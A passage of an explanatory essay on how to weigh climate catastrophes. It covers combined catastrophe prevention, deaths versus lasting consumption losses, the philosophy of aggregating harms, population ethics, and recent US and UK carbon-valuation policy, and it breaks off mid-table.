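The benefits of preventing several catastrophes add up while the costs multiply, because each new cost comes out of consumption that earlier costs have already reduced. In one example, preventing catastrophe A is worth half of consumption and costs a third of it, while preventing B or C is worth three-eighths each and costs a fifth each. All three pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at η = 2.

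| Catastrophes prevented | Gain, as a permanent rise in consumption |
|---|---|
| A only | 33% |
| B only | 28% |
| A and B | 39% |
| A, B and C | 37% |
| B and C | 41% |

If the society could prevent only one, it should choose A, but the best choice is to prevent B and C and live with A. Preventing all three would leave people with 43 percent of their consumption, while preventing only B and C would leave them with 64 percent. A government that dealt with the worst danger first and then considered the rest would make the wrong choice. Judging each danger separately works if η is 1, or if the costs and benefits are small even when added together.

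Martin and Pindyck applied their rule to seven dangers, using numbers they call speculative. They assume a climate catastrophe has a 0.4 percent chance of happening each year, would destroy 20 percent of consumption on average and would cost 4 percent of consumption to prevent.

| | η = 2 | η = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most that people would pay to prevent a climate catastrophe | 4.8% | 18% |
| Should they prevent it, given the other six dangers? | No | Yes |
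| Other dangers they should accept | earthquakes | earthquakes, storms, bioterrorism |

At η = 2, the climate project is worth more than it costs, but the society does better to spend the money on preventing a deadly virus, terrorism, floods and storms. At η = 4, people care much more about rare but very large losses, so the climate project ranks above the projects to prevent storms and bioterrorism. Small changes in the guesses could reverse either result, and the 4 percent cost assumed for the climate project is higher than the IPCC's estimates for limiting warming to 2°C.

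The same method applies to climate policy, which lowers the chance of catastrophe without removing it. At η = 4, people would pay 18 percent of consumption to remove the climate risk and about 11 percent to halve it, so the first half of the reduction is worth more than the second. The infinite losses of the dismal theorem can also arise here. With this distribution of climate losses, people would give up nearly all their consumption to prevent the catastrophe at some value of η below 5.

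### When the catastrophe kills

The losses in these examples are losses of consumption, and most climate models treat catastrophe the same way. But a disaster that killed a twentieth of the world's people might leave the survivors as rich as before. Martin and Pindyck argue that people would pay far more to avoid it than to avoid a 5 percent fall in everyone's consumption. If a life is worth 6 times lifetime consumption, a chance of death is about as bad as a percentage fall in consumption at least five times as large. Killing one person in twenty would therefore be about as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by at least a quarter.

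Martin and Pindyck already use a multiple of this kind for the deadly dangers among the seven they study. Their *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (2019) develops the idea and estimates that people should be willing to pay 10 percent or more of consumption every year to avoid major pandemics. People would pay more to avoid a pandemic if they also faced a risk of economic collapse, and vice versa.

A climate catastrophe would probably kill people, through famine or war, as well as reduce economic output. Modelling a famine that kills a tenth of humanity as a 10 percent loss of consumption understates the harm about fivefold.

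## Are many deaths worse than a lasting loss for everyone who follows?

Suppose that a run of failed harvests kills 500 million people who would each have lived another 40 years, a loss of 20 billion years of life. Suppose instead that warming kills nobody but takes 5 percent of everyone's consumption every year, in a world of ten billion people. Because this second loss never stops, its total may eventually exceed that of the famine.

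To find out when, let a year of life be worth four years' consumption, the value Daniel Bressler used for deaths from heat:

years until the lasting loss is larger = (L · v) / (N · s) = (20 billion × 4) / (10 billion × 0.05) = 160

Here L is the number of life-years lost to the famine, v is the value of a life-year in years of consumption, N is the number of people alive at any time, and s is the share of consumption they lose.

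The answer is proportional to v. Bressler also tried values of 1 and 16, which give 40 and 640 years. The value of life may also rise with income. In the earlier American example with η = 2, doubling consumption raised the value of a year of life from 5 to 11 times a year's consumption, which would raise the answer from 200 to 440 years. On that assumption, a richer world should accept a longer economic loss to prevent the same deaths.

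The famine happens at once, but most of the lasting loss comes later, so discounting reduces its weight. The weight of each year's loss falls by δ + (η − 1)g a year, where δ is the rate of pure time preference and g is growth in consumption per person. If the weight falls by more than 0.625 percent a year, the lasting loss never adds up to as much as the famine, even if it goes on forever.

| δ | η | Growth | Years until the lasting loss is larger |
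|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5% | 82 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 160 |
| 0.1% | 1 | any | 174 |
| 0.5% | 1 | any | 322 |
| 1.5% | 1 | any | never |
| 0 | 2 | 1.5% | never |

As in the one-tonne example, growth has no effect when η = 1. Growth brings forward the date when the lasting loss overtakes the famine if η is lower, and delays it if η is higher. With Nicholas Stern's values for δ and η, the lasting loss overtakes the famine after 174 years, but with the values William Nordhaus used in 2007, it never does.

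All these dates are based on the loss lasting as long as the warming, but people may adapt. If they adapt within 40 years, the famine is worse at all of Bressler's values.

### Should small losses add up?

About 20 billion people would live through the first 160 years of the lasting loss. Over an 80-year life, each would lose consumption worth about one year of life. The calculation therefore treats 40 people who each bear this loss as equal to one person who dies 40 years early, and philosophers disagree about whether that is right.

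John Broome, an Oxford philosopher trained in economics who helped write the IPCC's 2014 chapter on ethics, thinks that small losses count, as the title of his 2002 essay "All Goods Are Relevant" suggests. In *Climate Matters* (2012) he argues that governments should try to make the world better overall, which means weighing deaths against every other kind of harm.

In *Comparing Harms*, Alastair Norcross (1997) uses a chain of comparisons to defend adding up harms across people. One death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than a larger number of slightly smaller injuries. The chain continues down to broken ankles, sprained ankles and mild headaches. If A is less bad than B, and B is less bad than C, then A must be less bad than C, so one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches.

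Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the comparisons in the chain or deny that they carry over. The most plausible comparison to reject is the one involving death, but then one death would be worse than the mutilation of every other living creature. Denying that the comparisons carry over means that one outcome could be worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, without the first being worse than the third. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the comparisons went round in a circle, each option would be worse than one of the others, and the driver would have no right choice.

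He adds that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, yet few people think the government must impose one, although the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) uses risk to compare headaches with deaths. Most people would run a one-in-a-million risk of dying to avoid a day-long headache. If five million people each ran that risk, about five of them would die, which is worse than one death.

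Some critics object that nobody knows whom a higher speed limit kills. Likewise, nobody can say which heat deaths a tonne of carbon dioxide caused. Norcross replies with a story about a dictator who programs a computer to spare one of two prisoners at random. An official unplugs it, and both die. Nobody can say which prisoner would have lived, but Norcross argues that the official has done something as bad as killing one.

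Driving is also a weaker comparison for climate change because most people who die on the roads use them, whereas with warming there is much less overlap between the people who benefit and the people who die. Norcross points out, though, that children and people who die from exhaust fumes never agreed to the risk of driving.

### The case against adding up

The best-known example on the other side comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Waiting until the match ends would prolong his pain but not worsen his injury. Scanlon thinks Jones should be rescued at once, however many people are watching. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*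 (2006), the philosopher Chris Bertram doubted that most people share this conviction.

Scanlon's reason is that people must be able to justify what they do to each person it affects, one at a time, and no viewer loses anything comparable to Jones's pain. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, describes a difficulty with this view. If only individuals' complaints count, it is unclear why a rescuer should save two strangers instead of one, since neither of the two has more at stake than the one. The philosopher John Taurek accepted this and would have flipped a coin. Scanlon answered that the extra person breaks the tie. Zhang objects that a lottery weighted by numbers would also take account of the extra person, and that a tie-break gives no stronger reason to save a billion people than to save two. Scanlon later wrote that he had found this part of his book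 the least satisfactory.

Zhang's own solution is that each person separately has reason to want a rule that considers how many people are affected when the harms are comparable. Scanlon had proposed a similar limit, drawing on the work of the philosopher Frances Kamm. In one of Kamm's cases, a rescuer can either save one person or save another and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives.

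The most developed version is by Alex Voorhoeve of the London School of Economics, who first set it out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). On his view, a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is large enough to be relevant. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015) gives a test: the smaller harm counts if morality allows a person to spend their own money avoiding it rather than saving a stranger from the larger one. For example, a person may avoid becoming paraplegic instead of saving a stranger's life, but may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

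He cites an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, that asked about both cases.

| View | Can enough cases of paraplegia outweigh one death? | Can enough headaches? | Share giving these answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up all harms | Yes | Yes | 4% |
| Add up only relevant harms | Yes | No | 64% |
| Always help the worst off | No | No | 31% |

The sample probably attracted people with an interest in the question, so the shares say little about the general public.

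The hardest case for Voorhoeve involves three groups. Suppose a thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, and a billion lost fingers outweigh those thousand cases, but a lost finger is too small a harm to count against a death. On his view, a rescuer who can prevent either the paraplegia or the lost fingers should save the fingers. If the rescuer could also save a dying person, the fingers no longer count, and the rescuer should prevent the paraplegia. The dying person's presence changes who gets help, even though the rescuer leaves that person to die either way. Norcross, Derek Parfit and John Halstead, who also wrote the 2022 report on climate and extinction, all treat this as a decisive objection.

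Voorhoeve answers with an example. Someone with a spare room may live alone instead of taking in an asylum seeker. If an old friend to whom they owe a stay then asks for the room, they may no longer keep it empty, but they may give it to the asylum seeker. The friend's request changes what they may do even though the friend doesn't get the room. So the pattern isn't always absurd, but a promise creates a special duty to one person, and it is less clear that a stranger's need has the same effect. Kirsten Mann's *The relevance view* defends Voorhoeve's position against related charges of inconsistency.

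### Is a 5 percent loss large enough to count?

By Voorhoeve's test, a 5 percent loss probably does count against a death. An American who consumes $50,000 a year would lose $2,500 a year, or $200,000 over 80 years, and few people think morality requires someone to give up that much to save one stranger. A loss of 0.1 percent would cost the same person $50 a year, or $4,000 over 80 years, and letting a stranger die to keep that is much harder to defend. On this view, a small enough economic loss could never outweigh the famine, however long the loss lasted.

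Voorhoeve gives less weight to a loss when the person who suffers it is better off, so the 5 percent loss counts for less if incomes have tripled. It counts for more if it is unevenly spread. If one person in ten loses half their consumption and everyone else loses nothing, the average loss is still 5 percent, but each person affected loses the equivalent of ten years of life.

Climate policy also raises a problem that the headache cases leave out, which is how to weigh tiny risks spread over many people. At Bressler's rate of one death for every 7,309 tonnes, a million tonnes of carbon dioxide kill about 137 people. Shared among ten billion people, that is a risk of about one in 73 million each. If claims are judged by the risk each person faces, every claim against those emissions is smaller than a headache, even though the 137 people who die would have claims as strong as any if judged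 by what happens to them. A rule that ignores small claims and looks only at risks could therefore allow nearly any emissions if it judged each project separately. Adding up the claims avoids this problem, because a small risk to billions of people then counts the same as the deaths it causes.

### Priority to people who are worse off

Prioritarians give extra weight to the welfare of people who have little of it, on top of the weight that η gives to a poor person's dollar. One way is to add up the square roots of people's lifetime welfare.

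Suppose lifetime welfare is the number of good years a person lives. Dying at 40 instead of 80 then counts 47 times as much as losing one year out of 80, compared with 40 times in the plain sum. The lasting loss outweighs the famine after about 187 years instead of 160. If later people's lives contain twice as much welfare, it takes about 265 years.

The square root rule still adds up small losses, so it only postpones the date when they outweigh the deaths. Voorhoeve notes that this is true of standard prioritarian views in general. Only maximin, the extreme version, gives priority to preventing the deaths however long the loss lasts, because under it only the position of the worst off counts. It would instead give priority to preventing the lasting loss if that loss left somebody worse off than the famine's victims.

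Giving priority to the worse off affects the total harm from emissions more than it affects how deaths compare with lost income, since it more than tripled Bressler's equity-weighted social cost of carbon.

### People who may never exist

The comparison so far has used a fixed number of people. But many of the 500 million dead would have had children, and a catastrophe or a policy can change how many people ever live. To compare outcomes with different numbers of people, an economist or a government needs a view on whether more lives make the world better.

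- On the total view, the best outcome has the most welfare, added up over everyone who ever lives.
- On the average view, it has the most welfare per person.
- On the critical-level view, an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold, so the threshold comes off each person's welfare before adding up.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that, under the total view, any world of people with excellent lives is worse than some much larger world of people whose lives are barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

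| | 10 billion people with welfare of 100 | 2 trillion people with welfare of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Average view | 100 | 1 |
| Critical-level view, threshold of 10 | 0.9 trillion | −18 trillion |

The other views avoid this but have their own problems. On the average view, whether a couple should have a happy child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because they are part of the average. The average view also implies that if everybody's life were terrible, adding people whose lives were slightly less terrible would be an improvement. On the critical-level view with a threshold of 10, it would be better to create ten miserable people with welfare of −20 than 100 people with welfare of 5, whose lives are worth living, because the first makes the world worse by 300 and the second by 500.

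### If the victims would never have been born

Parfit also asked whether a policy can wrong people who owe their existence to it. In his depletion case, a society can conserve its resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for a few centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But the choice changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived even a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Conservation would therefore not have made the people who inherit the depleted world better off. If their lives are worth living, depletion seems to be bad for nobody.

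Climate policy also affects who is born, because a different energy system changes people's jobs, travel and families. Parfit thought depletion was clearly still wrong. He concluded that the reason can't depend on who exists, and that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no particular person. Others answer that a person can have a complaint without being worse off, for example if somebody knowingly creates conditions that will violate that person's rights.

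This non-identity problem is harder for Scanlon's side than for Broome's. If morality rests on what each person could reasonably complain about, people in 2200 may have no complaint about a 5 percent loss, because different people would have been born without it. The same reasoning applies to deaths. A woman who dies in a heatwave in 2150 would probably never have been born if governments had cut emissions in 2030. The problem therefore gives no reason to count distant deaths more than distant poverty, though it does separate both from harm to people already alive.

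### Is extinction a different kind of loss?

Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the largest difference between peace and the 99 percent war. But he believed the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old.

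In a world of ten billion people who each have 40 years left, the 99 percent war destroys 396 billion years of life and the total war 400 billion. The difference is 1 percent if only people now alive count. But if the population would otherwise have stayed at ten billion for the next 10,000 years, extinction also prevents 100 trillion years of life, 250 times as many as the total war destroys. On the total view, a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would then be as bad as five of the famines at the start of this section, and a 1 in 100,000 chance would be as bad as a twentieth of one.

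Many people reject the idea that the absence of future lives is a loss. On their view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction would then be terrible because ten billion people would die, not because nobody would live afterwards. This fits the common belief that couples have no duty to have happy children. The view's weakness is the non-identity problem. It implies that depleting resources harms almost nobody after the first few generations, because depletion also changes who is born.

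The size of the loss also depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If other dangers carry a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent, the expected future is about 1,000 years, and the 1 in 1,000 chance becomes half as bad as the famine. On the average and critical-level views, a long future adds value only if the people in it live well enough. On the total view, a war that kills 99 percent of people is worse than its death toll suggests, because the population may take centuries to recover. Parfit's gap between that war and one that kills everyone remains large only if the survivors recover.

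### What these views do inside climate models

Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, compared the total and average views in DICE. Their average view adds up the average welfare in each period, ignoring how many people live in each. They ran both with the UN's high and low population projections, which they extended beyond 2100.

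A larger population produces more emissions on either view. On the total view, the same warming also counts as a greater harm because more people suffer from it. On that view, the best carbon price in 2025 was 85 percent higher with the high population than with the low one, and by 2050 it was 120 percent higher. On the average view, the difference in 2025 was only 5 percent. A larger population also lowered the best peak temperature, because the higher price ended emissions sooner.

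On the total view, population growth offsets impatience. If the population grows by n percent a year and future welfare is discounted for impatience at δ percent a year, the weight on later people's average welfare changes by n − δ percent a year. The high and low population projections differ by about 1.4 percentage points of annual growth up to 2200. That difference has about the same effect on policy as changing δ from Stern's 0.1 percent to Nordhaus's 1.5 percent. Economists have argued about δ for decades but have rarely tested their assumptions about population.

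The total and average views also differ on whether a smaller population is better. On the total view, the low population projection is 60 percent worse than the medium one, and the high projection is 92 percent better. On the average view, the low projection is 0.6 percent better and the high one 0.5 percent worse. These percentages depend on the level of consumption at which the model sets welfare to zero.

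This creates a tension for people who support family planning as climate policy. Using the total view, Scovronick and colleagues find that moving from the medium to the low population projection would cut the near-term cost of meeting a temperature target by tens of billions of dollars a year, more than enough to pay for some education and family planning programmes. But the total view also counts the smaller population as a loss far larger than those savings. The programmes have other benefits that DICE leaves out, such as letting women decide how many children to have.

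DICE fixes the population in advance, so warming can't end it. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2017), in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, let warming raise the risk of extinction. They rank policies by:

U = N^β × average of [u(c) − u(c̄)]

N is the number of people who ever live, u(c) is the welfare formula, and c̄ is the consumption at which an extra life neither adds nor subtracts welfare on the total view. The formula gives the total view at β = 1 and the average view at β = 0. The paper gives every generation equal weight, so a later generation counts for less only because it may never exist. The yearly risk of extinction starts at 0.1 percent and rises by b for each degree of warming above 1°C. Nobody has data on b, so the paper tries values from one in ten million to one in a hundred.

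They then compared current trends, a 3°C limit and a 2°C limit. The table shows the best of these three paths at η = 2 and expresses b as the extra risk over a century spent at 3°C.

| Extra risk of extinction per century at 3°C | Best limit, average view | Best limit, total view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3°C | 3°C |
| About 1 in 50,000 | 3°C | 3°C |
| About 1 in 5,000 | 3°C | 2°C |
| About 1 in 500 | 3°C | 2°C |
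| About 1 in 50 | 2°C | 2°C |

Such small risks can determine the policy because the model adds up welfare over at least 10,000 years. With Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, the choice between the total and average views determines whether the limit is 2°C or 3°C. With Halstead's estimates of around 1 in 100,000, both views lead to 3°C. On the total view at η = 2, the 3°C limit beat current trends at every nonzero extinction risk tested, with or without ordinary economic damage.

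The IPCC has written that the choice between total and average welfare makes a great difference to climate policy. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021) think this difference may be exaggerated, because rival views may recommend the same policy once the empirical facts are taken into account. The table supports them when the risk is very small or large, but the views still disagree when it is in between.

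Dislike of inequality between generations (η) has a less predictable effect. A high η usually favours delay, but Méjean, Pottier and colleagues found in *When opposites attract* that this can reverse when warming threatens extinction. They tested 250 limits on total carbon dioxide emissions from 2015 to 2250. At η = 2.5 and β = 0.5, the best limit was 4,600 billion tonnes if warming added no extinction risk, and 2,800 billion if it added the smallest risk they tried. At η = 3, switching from the average to the total view lowered the best limit from 5,000 billion tonnes to under 1,600 billion, which would keep warming close to 2°C.

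People with a low η support strict limits because they care about a large and rich future population, while those with a high η can support them because they see a short history in which most people were fairly poor as especially bad. At the highest risk, 10 percent a year for each degree, the best policy is to emit more, because few later generations would exist to benefit from lower emissions.

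Both of these models count only extinction as a catastrophe, so a famine that killed 500 million people and left everyone else alive would not count as one. A later version, *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change* (2023), replaces extinction with a sharp fall in both population and consumption. Strict limits are still best at both low and high η, and the choice between the total and average views makes little difference at those extremes.

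## Should governments seek the best trade-off or set a limit?

Governments have to choose a climate policy while philosophers still disagree about how to count lives and economists about how to count damage. One approach is to seek the best trade-off by estimating the harm from each further tonne of carbon dioxide and cutting emissions for as long as cutting costs less than that harm. The other is to set a limit first, such as the Paris Agreement's 2°C, and then find the cheapest way to stay within it. Both produce a carbon price, which reflects the harm a tonne does under the first approach and the cost of avoiding a tonne under the second.

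### The case for a limit

Nicholas Stern and the American economist Joseph Stiglitz argued for limits in a 2021 paper. They think models like DICE understate the largest risks, so the path these models identify as best would be best only if those risks didn't exist. They also reject the assumption that emissions are the economy's only problem. Firms spend too little on research because rivals copy the results, and few people buy electric cars until there are enough chargers. A carbon price equal to the harm from a tonne of emissions can't fix all of this, so governments also need subsidies, standards and public investment. Stern and Stiglitz would start from the temperature limit that governments have already agreed and work out which policies would meet it. A commission they chaired in 2017 estimated that meeting the limit would take a carbon price of $50 to $100 a tonne by 2030.

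The cost of cutting emissions is also easier to estimate than the harm they cause, at least for the next decade or two, because engineers can price a heat pump today but nobody can yet observe the damage in 2200. In 2020 Noah Kaufman of Columbia University and his colleagues estimated that the United States would need a carbon price of $34 to $64 in 2025 to be on course for net-zero emissions by 2050. The top of that range is less than twice the bottom, while the GIVE model's range for the harm from a tonne runs from $44 to $413. But Kaufman's team took the 2050 goal as given.

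A limit makes most sense where harm rises sharply past some point. Martin Weitzman showed this in 1974 by comparing a fixed price on pollution with a fixed quantity, when the government is unsure what cutting will cost:

advantage of the price = σ² · (c − b) / (2c²)

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about costs, c is how fast the cost of cutting rises with each further tonne cut, and b is how fast the harm rises with each further tonne emitted. A fixed price lets firms cut less if cutting turns out to be expensive, while a fixed quantity does not. That flexibility is useful when a few more tonnes do little extra harm (b is small), but dangerous when they might push the climate over a threshold (b is large). One year's emissions barely change the total in the air, which favours a price in the short run. Over a century, a known tipping point would favour a limit. But nobody knows exactly where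 the tipping points are, and averaging over the possibilities makes the expected harm rise gradually, which weakens the case for a limit.

### The trade-off inside a limit

Setting a limit still requires someone to choose, for example, 2°C over 1.8°C or 2.5°C. In 2021 the economists Joseph Aldy, Matthew Kotchen, Robert Stavins and James Stock objected to the case for limits, arguing that a price derived from a target is only as good as the target, and that politicians choose targets without showing how they weighed the gains against the costs.

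A temperature limit implies a judgement about how much harm emissions do, which can be estimated in dollars with Nordhaus's DICE model. The best path in DICE reaches 2.6°C, with a carbon price of $115 a tonne in 2050, while staying below 2°C requires $200. A government that insists on 2°C therefore acts as if the last tonne emitted in 2050 did $200 of harm. It may have good reasons, but that price is too high according to DICE's damage estimates.

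The overpayment is small, however, about 0.2 percent of total consumption. It is worth paying as insurance if the limit makes losing a fifth of all consumption one percentage point less likely. That is plausible, though nobody can show it. Doing too little, by staying with current policies, costs about ten times as much in DICE. A limit does hide the trade-off, but the cost it hides here is a weak argument against it.

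A more practical weakness of limits is that the world can miss them. The UN Environment Programme now sees no chance of staying below 1.5°C. Governments can't use a limit that nobody can meet to decide how much to cut next year, unless they replace it or plan to bring temperatures back down later. They can use an estimate of the harm from a tonne of emissions at any temperature.

### America's official price for carbon

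In 2008 a federal appeals court rejected the US government's analysis of its fuel-economy standards because it gave no value to cutting carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the right value was certainly not zero. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), the Obama administration then set up a working group of agencies, which published common values in 2010. The group averaged the results of three climate-economy models, DICE, FUND and PAGE.

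| Year set | Main value per tonne of CO2 | Discount rate | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2019 | $1 to $8 | 7% and 3% | United States only |
| 2021 | $51 | 3% | Worldwide |
| 2023 | $190 | 2% | Worldwide |
| 2025 | none | | |

The figures are for emissions in slightly different years and are not adjusted for inflation. The first Trump administration used similar models in 2019 but got low values because it left out harm abroad and discounted future harm more steeply. The Biden administration restored the earlier values, adjusted for inflation, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replaced them in 2023.

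The social cost of carbon rose from $51 to $190 a tonne mainly because of a lower discount rate and newer science and economics. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the newer science and economics raised the value by a little over half, from $89 under the old method to $140 under the new one, both at a discount rate of 2.5 percent. Cutting the rate to 1.5 percent raised it again, to $380. Much of the new evidence concerns deaths, which hardly figured in the models behind the $51 but make up about half of the total in GIVE, one of three sources of damage estimates that the EPA used in 2023.

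President Trump withdrew the government's dollar values for greenhouse gas emissions on his first day back in office in January 2025. Jeffrey Clark, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, then told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) to stop putting a dollar value on emissions, even where a court requires them to count the tonnes. He argued that setting very uncertain climate figures against firmer costs misleads the public and leads to bad decisions. Some of the uncertainties he listed are real and large, including future growth, population and the discount rate. He also listed whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, but the evidence has settled that they are.

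Clark's argument is a reason to publish a wide range of estimates. Leaving the harm out has the same effect on the total as setting it at zero, a value that almost no estimate supports. The 2008 court rejected that step. Clark noted that the Supreme Court has never required agencies to value emissions. If appeals courts do, he wrote, agencies should ask the Justice Department whether they may decline to follow those rulings in other cases.

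### Health benefits without a dollar value

In January 2026 the EPA took a similar step for ordinary air pollution. In a rule on new gas turbines, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. These benefits had dominated American cost-benefit analysis. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, EPA rules supplied 71 percent of the monetised benefits of all major federal regulations between 2006 and 2016, and cleaner air accounted for 95 percent of the EPA's share.

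EPA (2026) argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. For smaller rules it had multiplied tonnes of pollution by a national average benefit per tonne, although a tonne released near a city does more harm than one released in a desert. It also questioned whether further cuts still save lives where the air already meets national standards. The agency said it would keep counting emissions and return to dollar values once it trusted the modelling.

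Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answered that the EPA had published ranges alongside its central estimates for decades, with the approval of successive expert panels. They added that the agency still states compliance costs in dollars, although those are also uncertain. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that large studies in the United States, Europe and Canada have found that deaths rise with fine particles even at low concentrations, with no apparent safe level. The EPA's point about averages is fair, but it is a reason for more detailed modelling, which the agency already does for its largest rules.

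The EPA expects the turbine rule to cut nitrogen oxides by no more than about 300 tons in 2032, so the health benefit the agency left out was probably small. The precedent matters more, as the agency has since left health benefits out of its final standards for municipal waste incinerators and out of a proposal to relax controls on plants that sterilise equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Leaving out these benefits also weakens the case for climate policy, because fewer deaths from smoke are among the quickest benefits of burning less fuel.

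### Repealing the endangerment finding

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must regulate a pollutant from cars once it finds that the pollutant may endanger public health or welfare. The EPA made that finding for greenhouse gases in 2009 and revoked it on 12 February 2026, along with every greenhouse gas standard for cars and trucks.

The EPA repealed the endangerment finding mainly for legal reasons. It now reads the Clean Air Act as covering pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, such as smog, and believes Congress never authorised it to regulate vehicles to protect the global climate. Critics reply that the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the act. The agency had also planned to dispute the climate science but dropped that argument from the final rule (Tandon, Keating and colleagues, 2026, *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment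 finding' mean for climate action?*). Environmental groups have challenged the repeal in court.

The EPA also called the standards futile, because even ending all emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature by less than the margin of error. That arithmetic is right. The agency expects the repeal to add 8.3 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2055, which would warm the world by about 0.004°C. But about 370 decisions of that size would add up to all the human-caused warming so far. At Daniel Bressler's rate of one death for every 7,309 tonnes, the repeal would also kill about 1.1 million people by 2300. Requiring a measurable effect on global temperature would rule out almost any policy considered on its own.

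EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) estimates that the repeal will save $1.3 trillion, of which $1.1 trillion comes from cheaper vehicles and $200 billion from chargers that people won't need to buy. The agency's full analysis also includes what drivers will pay for extra fuel and repairs, and its results range from a net cost of $180 billion to a net gain of $920 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026). None of these figures includes climate damage or illness from dirtier air.

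Tsai (2026), in *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*, traces the range to two assumptions. The repeal loses $180 billion under the government's standard forecast of fuel prices when fuel costs are counted over a vehicle's whole life. Counting only the first two and a half years of fuel costs gives a gain of $790 billion, and also assuming oil at $47 a barrel raises the gain to $920 billion. Oil cost $106 a barrel when Tsai wrote in April 2026, during the war with Iran.

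The EPA ignored most of the fuel savings because buyers pay little extra for efficient cars, which the agency takes as a sign that these cars have drawbacks that roughly cancel the later savings. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, tested this idea with a model of the car market and found that the drawbacks were real but worth about $114 billion, compared with the $665 billion of fuel savings that the EPA had excluded. The institute's estimates cover only cars and other light vehicles from 2026 to 2050.

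| Effect of the repeal for light vehicles | Value |
|---|---|
| Car buyers, before fuel (mainly lower prices) | +$717 billion |
| Car buyers, extra fuel | −$887 billion |
| Carmakers' profits | +$864 billion |
| Climate damage | −$1.4 trillion |
| Total | about −$710 billion |

Without the row for climate damage, the repeal would be a net gain of nearly $700 billion, because carmakers gain $864 billion while car buyers lose $170 billion. The result depends on the social cost of carbon. If the repeal for light vehicles adds roughly the 7.2 billion tonnes that the EPA once expected the standards to save, the climate row is equivalent to about $190 a tonne, and the repeal breaks even at about $95. It would be a net gain at the official 2021 value and a net loss at the 2023 value. It might also be a net gain if only harm within the United States counted, since Kopits and colleagues estimate that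 harm at $46 to $99 a tonne with deaths included.

The repeal looks worse when air pollution is counted. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) now estimates a loss of more than $800 billion for light vehicles. It estimates about $780 billion of further damage from air pollution if the government also carries out its planned repeal of the standards for power plants.

### Britain starts from the target

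In 2009, British officials stopped valuing carbon by the harm it does and began valuing it by the cost of meeting the country's emissions targets. Every department now uses the same figures. The central value for a tonne emitted in 2030 is £280, in 2020 prices, with a range from £140 to £420. At the central value, a railway or home insulation scheme passes if it saves carbon for less than £280 a tonne. If all departments follow this rule, the country meets its target at the lowest cost.

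In 2021 officials raised the figure for 2030 from about £80 to £280, mainly because Parliament had tightened the 2050 target from an 80 percent cut in emissions to net zero. Estimates of the harm done by each tonne emitted played no part. The new figure is about $360, near the top of the EPA's 2023 range for 2030, but that is a coincidence.

When carbon is valued this way, cheaper clean technology lowers the official value of a tonne, even though the tonne does as much harm as before. That makes sense if a government only wants to know how to reach its target, but the government can't use the value to judge whether the target is too strict or too loose. The value also lasts only as long as the target, and in October 2025 the opposition Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which contains the target. The American value was based on evidence about harm, but it has already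 disappeared.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

Both approaches become harder to defend if, as Curtin and Burgess argue, the damage from warming is too uncertain to estimate. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know, or can't agree on, which model is right, how likely each outcome is or how to value it. Several decision rules need no probabilities.

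Suppose a government can choose between three levels of warming in 2100: 2.8°C at no extra cost, 2.4°C for 0.6 percent of income, or 2°C for 2 percent. These costs are illustrative. The table shows each cost plus the damage from warming, using four estimates from the literature. The last row counts only damage from warming beyond today's 1.4°C.

| Income lost in 2100, damage plus cost | 2.8°C | 2.4°C | 2°C |
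|---|---|---|---|
| First DICE (1.33% lost at 3°C) | 1.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| DICE of 2023 (3.1%) | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| Howard and Sterner (9%) | 7.8% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
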